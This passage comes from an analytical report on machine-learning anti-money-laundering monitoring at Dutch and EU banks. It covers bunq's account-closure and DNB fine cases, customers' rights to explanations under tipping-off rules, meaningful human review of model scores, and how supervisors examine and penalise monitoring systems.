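A second bunq customer had more success by challenging the closure of his account as well as asking for data. According to Kifid, he opened the account in February 2024, and bunq closed it five weeks later with immediate effect. Bunq's message referred to "service misuse for illegal activities" but did not identify any payment. The bank held his balance for four months, including €14,000 that he said came from an inheritance. When he complained, bunq answered that the ban on tipping off prevented it from saying more.

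Kifid disagreed. The ban covers the report, but nothing in Dutch anti-money laundering law obliges a bank to hide its reason for ending the relationship. Because bunq had not substantiated its suspicion, it had not shown that its own terms allowed the closure. bunq later discovered that the customer lived outside the European Economic Area, which was a valid ground for closure, but it had not relied on this at the time. In a non-binding ruling, Kifid told bunq to restore the relationship within four weeks. It rejected the customer's request for the investigation file because the file could reveal what triggers the monitoring system.

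Secrecy therefore lets a bank refuse a request for its file but does not help it prove that the closure was justified. In a binding decision of March 2026, Kifid (2026) upheld another account closure, which bunq had based on crypto investments and signs of improper use. In another binding decision, Kifid (2026) ordered bunq to restore an account and pay the customer €3,029.80.

Suppose a model flags the café owner because she deposited €48,000 in cash between March and May, three times her usual amount, while her card takings stayed flat. An analyst asks for an explanation. Her till records account for €30,000 of the cash. The bank files a SAR and closes the account.

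| Information | Can the bank tell her? |
|---|---|
| The closing date, the clause in the terms, and how to complain | Yes |
| That she could not document €18,000 of the cash | Yes, because this is the reason for the closure |
| Her payments, the documents she sent and her risk score | Usually; bunq gave De Winter data of this kind |
| That a payment raised an alert and an employee then investigated | Yes under the Dutch rulings; doubtful from July 2027 |
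| The model's features, weights and threshold | The bank may refuse if this is necessary and proportionate |
| The analyst's notes | The same, although the bank may need some of the facts to defend the closure |
| Whether the bank filed a SAR, what it contained, and any contact with the financial intelligence unit | Never |

The second row is the most useful to her because she can contest the decision if she finds the missing receipts. It also reveals nothing about the model beyond what she had already learned from the analyst's questions.

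If a bank used the AMLR's exception for SARs to explain every account closure except those that followed a SAR, its silence would reveal the SAR. It should therefore give the same kind of explanation whether or not it filed a SAR, based on the due diligence facts, and answer every question about reports with the same refusal to comment. If it reassured some customers that it had not reported them, others could infer from its refusal to comment that it had reported them.

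Sometimes a bank suspects a customer because of something the customer must not know, such as a question from the financial intelligence unit. The bank then needs an independent ground for closing the account, or it will struggle to defend the closure.

Under the Payment Accounts Directive, a bank that refuses a consumer a basic account must give the specific reason, unless doing so would conflict with anti-laundering law. The bank can usually give unverified income as the reason without describing its risk score.

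### How an authority can check for the customer

Where the bank may not answer, the data protection authority can look on the customer's behalf. The Dutch Banking Association quotes recital 157 of the AMLR, which describes the procedure for information related to a SAR. In the café owner's case it would work as follows:

1. She asks the bank for her data and an explanation, and receives a partial refusal.
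2. She asks the authority to check whether the bank processed her data lawfully.
3. The authority uses its powers under the GDPR to obtain the data and any other information it needs. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy.
4. It can check, for example, whether the cash figures were correct, whether the model used data about her religion, and whether the refusal was proportionate.
5. It tells her that it has made all the necessary checks and whether the processing was lawful.

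The customer may learn no more than that. If she disagrees with a binding decision by the authority, she can challenge it in court. The CJEU confirmed in SCHUFA that such decisions are subject to full judicial review.

This is a safeguard against wrong data and unlawful processing, but it doesn't replace an explanation. The authority can't know that the missing €18,000 came from a street festival unless she tells it, and she won't think to mention it if nobody has told her about the €18,000. The authority also judges data processing rather than the bank's contract with her, so she would normally go to Kifid or a court to get the account back. The delay Metikoš fears is a serious problem for a café that can't take card payments in the meantime.

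### What makes human review meaningful

European data protection authorities, quoted in a document published by the Tweede Kamer, require human intervention under the GDPR to be more than a symbolic act. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

An analyst who needs a manager's permission to keep an account open, but not to close it, lacks authority in practice. An analyst who sees the score and three leading features, but not the customer's reply, lacks information. The test does not include time, although the other conditions depend on it. An analyst who has to confirm 120 closures in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, which is too little to read three months of payments.

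Reviewers may defer to a wrong score even when they can see all the evidence and are free to disagree. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time, respectively. All of them had the full image and could reject the suggestion. A bank file is a different kind of evidence, but it is often more ambiguous than a scan, which gives the analyst more reason to rely on the score.

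Reviewers are sometimes right to defer to a model. In a test by Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud analysts were faster and more accurate with a model's score than without it. But a bank also needs its reviewers to disagree with the model when it is wrong.

A very low rate of disagreement between reviewers and a model is still a warning. Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three categories by computer in 2014, and clerks changed fewer than one result in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group. But the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was wrong. Suppose reviewers reject ten of the 1,000 account closures a model recommends. They may have caught every error if the model was wrong ten times, but at most a fifth of the errors if it was wrong 50 times.

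A bank can test whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations by planting some in their normal work. For example, it could take 100 past cases that senior staff have cleared, attach a recommendation to close the account to each, and block the closures from taking effect. If reviewers reject 30 of the 100 recommendations, they catch about 30% of such errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 40%. Review of that quality would be hard to call meaningful. The bank could then hide the model's score until the analyst has recorded a first opinion, and run the test again.

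Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than human review. The evidence that reviewers defer to models gives this view some support. A senior manager who answers for the whole system can change the model, whereas a reviewer can only correct individual cases, and often doesn't. But accountability for the system does little for the café owner, who needs somebody to read her receipts. Article 76 will in any case require banks in the European Union to provide human intervention when they refuse or end a customer relationship.

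### Whether closing an alert needs a person

A triage model that closes an alert spares the customer an investigation, so the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions hardly applies. The court in The Hague treated even a hit as having no consequences until someone acted on it, and closing an alert affects the customer even less. The AMLR probably doesn't require a person to be involved either.

The Dutch data protection authority is stricter about fraud. It wants a person, not an algorithm, always to be the first to assess a fraud signal, according to Drimble's *Niet AI, maar de mens moet fraudesignalen verwerken, vindt de privacywaakhond* (2026). Applying this rule to laundering alerts would end triage by the model. In the earlier example, analysts would have to read the 7,790 alerts that the model closes each year. At half an hour each, this would take about 3,900 hours and find some 30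 true cases, or one in every 260 alerts. Analysts who knew how rare true cases were would probably read the alerts less carefully.

The authority's position makes more sense for signals that lead to action against someone. If a high score would block an account, a person should review the case before the block, or within hours after it if waiting would let the money leave the account.

Automatic closing has a different weakness. When the model wrongly closes an alert about a launderer, nobody complains, because the launderer has no reason to and his victims don't know the alert existed. The bank therefore has to look for these errors itself, without the complaints that may expose a fault in the model when it wrongly closes a customer's account. The random checks that the Dutch Banking Association describes do this at a reasonable cost if the samples are large enough. A bank could also send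 a customer's third closed alert within a year to an analyst, who would review all three together without seeing the scores.

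## How supervisors examine these models

Supervisors can look for mistakes that customers never complain about, such as alerts a model wrongly closed. They mostly do this by sampling customers and comparing each customer's payments with what the bank noticed, recorded and reported. This method works well for finding missed reports but rarely reveals bias or confounding, which show up only when someone compares thousands of customers.

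### From the first request to the fine

DNB, the Dutch central bank, fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million in 2025 for inadequate checks on high-risk customers. bunq objected, and DNB's decision rejecting the objection, *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), describes the examination step by step.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March and April 2022 | DNB requests documents and announces the purpose, scope and timetable |
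| May and June 2022 | DNB names 15 private and 11 business customers. Within two weeks it wants their complete files, every alert with its assessment, all reports to the financial intelligence unit, and all payments over 17 months |
| July 2022 | DNB discusses five files with bunq and finds information missing from nearly all of them; bunq sends more |
| September 2022 | DNB adds six recently accepted customers and asks bunq to choose another four |
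| February 2023 | DNB sends preliminary findings; bunq responds with a plan for improvement |
| June 2023 | DNB sends its final findings |
| October 2024 | DNB completes a penalty report |
| May 2025 | DNB imposes the fine |
| October 2025 | DNB rejects bunq's objection |

DNB chose the private customers partly with its own model, which picks out people who differ statistically from the rest. Its features include countries, payment volume, volume relative to age, and the number of alerts and reports. According to bunq, the model is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats customers as unusual if only a few splits separate them from everyone else. bunq complained that such a model could be biased and was a black box. DNB replied that the model only flags files that may be worth reading and that its staff make the final choice, which is much the same defence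 banks give for their own alerts.

DNB found the ongoing monitoring inadequate in 24 of the 36 files. By bunq's count, eight of the ten newest files passed, although bunq had chosen four of those itself. DNB had looked for unusual customers, so the failure rate can't be applied to bunq's customers as a whole. DNB argued that the law requires adequate checks on every customer, so the sample need not be representative. That is a good legal argument, but nobody can use such a sample to estimate a model's recall or compare its treatment of different groups.

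DNB based the fine on four of the files. One customer's payments had triggered no alerts, although DNB considered them striking for someone so young. For two other customers, the system had flagged some payments but missed others, some of which were much larger. DNB also found that analysts had closed alerts as "not unusual" without giving a reason.

Examiners also question staff. DNB interviewed staff at the payment company CCV and sent the company the written records for comment before settling its findings (*Beslissing op bezwaar*, 2022). An examiner might ask an analyst why she closed an alert, or a developer why a €20,000 transfer scored lower than a €2,000 one. The examiner might also ask a manager to say who accepted a known weakness.

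American examiners look more directly at the software. Under their joint manual, they check whether the bank's thresholds suit its risks and whether someone independent has validated the monitoring method. They then test a sample of alerts and SAR decisions themselves.

### The evidence a bank should have ready

Evidence that a bank assembles after the examination may come too late. In June 2025, three years after DNB had asked for the files, bunq explained that its analysts had reviewed many alerts in batches, and sent lists to prove it. The lists were undated, and DNB could not match their reference numbers to the alerts it already knew about. DNB concluded that the lists did not weaken its findings, and added that the reviews would have been inadequate anyway. It relied on a 2017 ruling, discussed in *Noot onder CBb 20 juli 2017* (Affourtit, 2017), that requires a firm to show that any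 records the examiners did not see already existed at the time.

A bank therefore needs dated records that link each alert to the model version, the data and the person who handled it. These records would also help the bank give supervisors the explanations that AMLA's draft guidelines call for. The following evidence would answer most of an examiner's likely questions.

| Subject | Likely question | Evidence |
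|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why did this payment raise an alert when a larger one did not? | Both scores, the model version in use that day, and a rerun that changes one feature at a time |
| Explanation | Why did the model close this alert? | The reason stored at the time, the threshold in force, and the latest review of a sample of closed alerts |
| Bias | Why does the model flag one nationality three times as often as others? | False positive rates by group with confidence intervals, and the less harmful models the bank tried |
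| Bias | Why does this indicator carry so much weight? | The number of reported cases and of false alerts it produced |
| Confounding | Has the model learned to recognise laundering or the habits of past investigators? | A description of whom the bank investigated and why, results by year and team, and random samples from below the threshold |
| Confounding | Did the bank have this information when the alert arose? | The date and source of each feature's value |

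DNB's findings against bunq most directly raise the question about two payments. A bank that stores explanations only for alerts will also find this question the hardest to answer, because the larger payment triggered no alert and so has no stored explanation.

### bunq against the Dutch central bank

DNB's powers in that examination depended partly on an earlier dispute. After examining bunq in 2018, DNB found several breaches of the Dutch anti-money-laundering act and issued an instruction, a binding order to fix them. bunq went to court, the first time a bank had sued the regulator over such a fundamental issue, according to bunq (2022). The case ended at the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law.

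The main issue was how a bank finds out what a customer wants an account for. Instead of asking new private customers, bunq gave them a "regular user profile", which it had built from its customer data with the help of AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month, and a balance of no more than €10,000. The vast majority of customers stayed within the limits. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* explains that bunq kept checking whether each customer still fitted the profile and asked questions when one did not. For example, it would ask a customer with an ordinary salary about a €40,000 deposit.

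Computable reports that DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer explicitly about the purpose of their account. DNB argued that bunq had to investigate each customer rather than rely on an assumption about customers in general. In its view, bunq learned the purpose of an account only once monitoring had begun, although the law required it to know beforehand. DNB also argued that bunq could not recognise unusual payments if it compared everyone with the same profile.

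In October 2022 the tribunal rejected both arguments. The act requires a bank to know enough about the purpose of an account to assess the risk, but does not prescribe how. A reasoned assumption could be enough, and DNB had not proved that bunq's assumption was inadequate. The objection to the monitoring failed because it depended on the objection to the profile. bunq could also update its business customers' files from information it already had, without questioning the customers again.

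bunq lost on other points. The tribunal upheld DNB's findings on three duties, which DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists: investigating the source of customers' money, establishing who ultimately owns a business customer, and checking politically exposed persons, meaning people in prominent public positions. However, it struck out DNB's demands that bunq commission an external validation and provide a management statement, because neither was necessary to end the breaches.

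The headline of DutchNews' *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022) is accurate, but the tribunal did not find that bunq's method detected laundering well. Bird & Bird welcomes the ruling, arguing that payments usually reveal more about customers than their own statements do. But a launderer's answer on a form, even a false one, gives the bank something to compare his payments with, and a money mule who made 20 payments a month and kept his balance below €10,000 would have fitted bunq's profile.

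The argument could come up again under the AMLR. Its rules on the purpose of an account are more detailed than the Dutch act's, but they also require banks to collect the information only where necessary.

### What the ruling did to the burden of proof

DNB now acknowledges that to fine a bank, it must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the bank did not achieve the result the act requires. It also accepts that an open rule calls for more detailed evidence than a precise one, which is why the 2025 decision has 93 pages on four customers. DNB had to amend the fines it imposed on bunq in 2020, and a Rotterdam court then reduced them sharply.

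The ruling also affected what DNB examines. In its 2025 decision, DNB did not comment on how bunq had combined rules with machine learning, because it regards the design as primarily the bank's concern. It looked only at the results in the customer files.

This gives banks room to try new methods and protects them from a supervisor who prefers the old ones. But a model can produce acceptable files for a few dozen customers while its output still depends on nationality or the habits of past investigators. To find such faults, DNB would have to examine the model's data and test results, which it may still do. It would then have to prove that the fault led to a breach.

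### The central bank's questions and answers

DNB had started to change its approach before it lost the case. Its *From recovery to balance*, published in September 2022, outlined future supervision focused on concrete risks and included chapters on smarter customer due diligence and smarter transaction monitoring. In May 2024, DNB replaced its old guideline with a set of questions and answers and good practices, in which it accepts the use of models in monitoring (DNB, 2024).

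The new document separates three kinds of text more clearly than the draft did. The law binds banks. The answers give DNB's interpretation of it, and a bank may depart from them if it can show that its own method also complies. The good practices are examples that banks do not have to follow.

Banks filled in some of the detail themselves through the Dutch Banking Association (NVB), which published criteria for choosing models in June 2024, including explainability, fairness and reliability (NVB, 2024). A companion document, NVB's *Models in alert and event generation*, describes its conditions as considerations, not minimum requirements. A bank can therefore cite these documents to show that its approach is normal in the industry, but following them does not protect it if an examiner finds that it missed obvious laundering.

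### Penalties for badly designed monitoring

Authorities in other countries have penalised firms for faults in how they designed, tuned and tested their monitoring systems. The best-known cases mainly concern fixed rules, but most of these faults could also occur with a model.

| Firm and year | Fault in the monitoring | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank, 2018 | Limited the number of alerts to what its staff could handle | About $613 million, for this and other failures |
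| HSBC in the United Kingdom, 2021 | Chose scenarios poorly, did not test and update thresholds properly, and did not check that the data were complete | £63.9 million |
| TD Bank in the United States, 2024 | Left most of its payment volume unmonitored for years | About $3 billion, for this and other failures |
| Coinbase Europe, 2025 | Made coding errors that kept some 30 million transactions from being fully checked | €21.5 million |

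The U.S. Bank case is the most instructive for banks that use machine learning. The bank's staff had sampled transactions just below the alert limits, and between 30% and 80% of them led to SARs. The bank responded by ending the tests instead of lowering the limits. A bank that sets a model's threshold based on the size of its team should expect the same criticism if it doesn't test transactions below the threshold or ignores the results.

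No supervisor appears to have fined a bank for bias in laundering detection or for being unable to explain a laundering model. The closest case is the bunq fine, where DNB objected that analysts, rather than a model, had given no reason for closing alerts. Žigman (2026), who heads Croatia's financial services supervisor, writes in *Stronger cooperation on EU level has no alternative in money laundering fight* that explainability may be the most challenging demand in the field.

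DNB has surveyed banks about bias and published advice on it, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has issued non-binding rulings. The Dutch data protection authority went further in 2021, when it fined the tax administration €2.75 million, partly because a system that selected childcare benefit claims for checks had used applicants' nationality. The authority could apply the same data protection law to a bank.

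### Whether supervisors reward over-reporting

Fines for missed reports strongly encourage the defensive filing that the Wolfsberg Group describes. Suppose a report costs €100 of an analyst's time. bunq's fine rested on four files, or €650,000 per file. By this rough calculation, reporting a doubtful case is worthwhile if the chance that a supervisor will find and punish the omission is greater than one in 6,500. Supervisors don't calculate fines per file, but the large gap between the fine and the cost of a report explains why analysts report when in doubt.

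Dutch practice adds to this pressure. According to TechCentral.ie's *Fintech Bunq fined for insufficient money laundering investigation* (2025), bunq had reported suspicious customers to the financial intelligence unit, but DNB held that it should also have reported all their suspicious transfers. Breaching the Dutch act can also be a crime. Members of parliament asked, in questions published by the Tweede Kamer, whether public prosecutors agreed with the official position that banks need not fear making mistakes.

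Supervisors may also influence which customers banks suspect. Dutch members of parliament asked whether supervisors' questionnaires pushed firms to treat churches and charities as high-risk. According to the answer published by the Tweede Kamer, a search of the financial intelligence unit's records found 20 reported transactions involving charities that the unit had declared suspicious from 2020 to 2022, all involving the same charity. The search may have missed some cases, but it gives little support for treating charities in general as risky.

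DNB replies that it judges the quality of monitoring, not the number of alerts or reports. In its decision on bunq's objection, it accepted that no system catches everything and that a bank may miss an occasional sign of risk. It expects banks to ask customers only for information that their risk justifies, and it limited the fine to cases involving high-risk customers. It also criticised bunq for having no visible logic in which payments it reported, a problem that more reports alone would not have solved.

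The reply convincingly explains what DNB wants, but it doesn't remove the incentive to over-report. If bunq had reported every doubtful payment by these four customers and thousands of innocent payments by others, it would probably have avoided part of the criticism and faced no penalty for the excess. DNB could correct this by including among the 36 files some customers whom the bank had reported, questioned repeatedly or cut off, and asking whether it had good reason. Such a sample would also reveal failures like one that Retail Banker International mentions, in which a German bank's faulty automated controls blocked thousands of customers' accounts.

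### Several supervisors and one model

A bank must answer for its model to every authority that supervises it, but each authority examines a different aspect of how the bank uses it. ABN AMRO, for example, is large enough for the European Central Bank (ECB) to supervise its financial soundness directly. The Dutch central bank (DNB) supervises its controls against money laundering, and fined it €8.5 million for inadequate ongoing monitoring in 2023 and 2024, according to DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan ABN AMRO Bank*. The Dutch data protection authority supervises its use of personal data.

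EU law excludes the supervision of anti-money laundering controls from the ECB's tasks. But the ECB's *Anti-money laundering* explains that the ECB takes laundering risk into account because laundering can threaten a bank's soundness, and that the law obliges it to cooperate with anti-money laundering supervisors. If a model missed a whole type of laundering, DNB could therefore fine the bank, and the ECB could also make demands if the failure revealed weak management.

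AMLA will take over part of DNB's role. AMLA says it plans to start supervising selected firms directly in 2028 and is developing common tools for the national supervisors that will remain responsible for the rest. It will start with up to 40 high-risk firms that operate across several countries, and examine them in joint teams with national staff. National supervisors will use increasingly similar methods to examine banks outside this group. The European Banking Authority has done some of the preparatory work. It reviewed 40 national authorities over six years and found that most now had supervisory plans and manuals for their examiners, Mondo Visione reports.

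The outcome is less clear when authorities want different things. DNB thought bunq's system should have flagged a young customer with striking payments. Another bank might respond by giving age more weight in its model. This could satisfy DNB but also lead to complaints that the model treats young people unfairly, and DNB could not guarantee that the data protection authority would accept the change.

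The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar overlap in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. It allowed the competition authority to consider whether Meta had complied with the GDPR, but required it to consult the data protection authorities and not to contradict their decisions. If the same reasoning applies to anti-money laundering supervisors, DNB or AMLA could examine a model for bias but would have to follow any decision the data protection authority had already made about it. A bank that changes how its model uses age should therefore prepare the same figures for both authorities, showing how many more launderers the change finds and how many more innocent young customers it flags.
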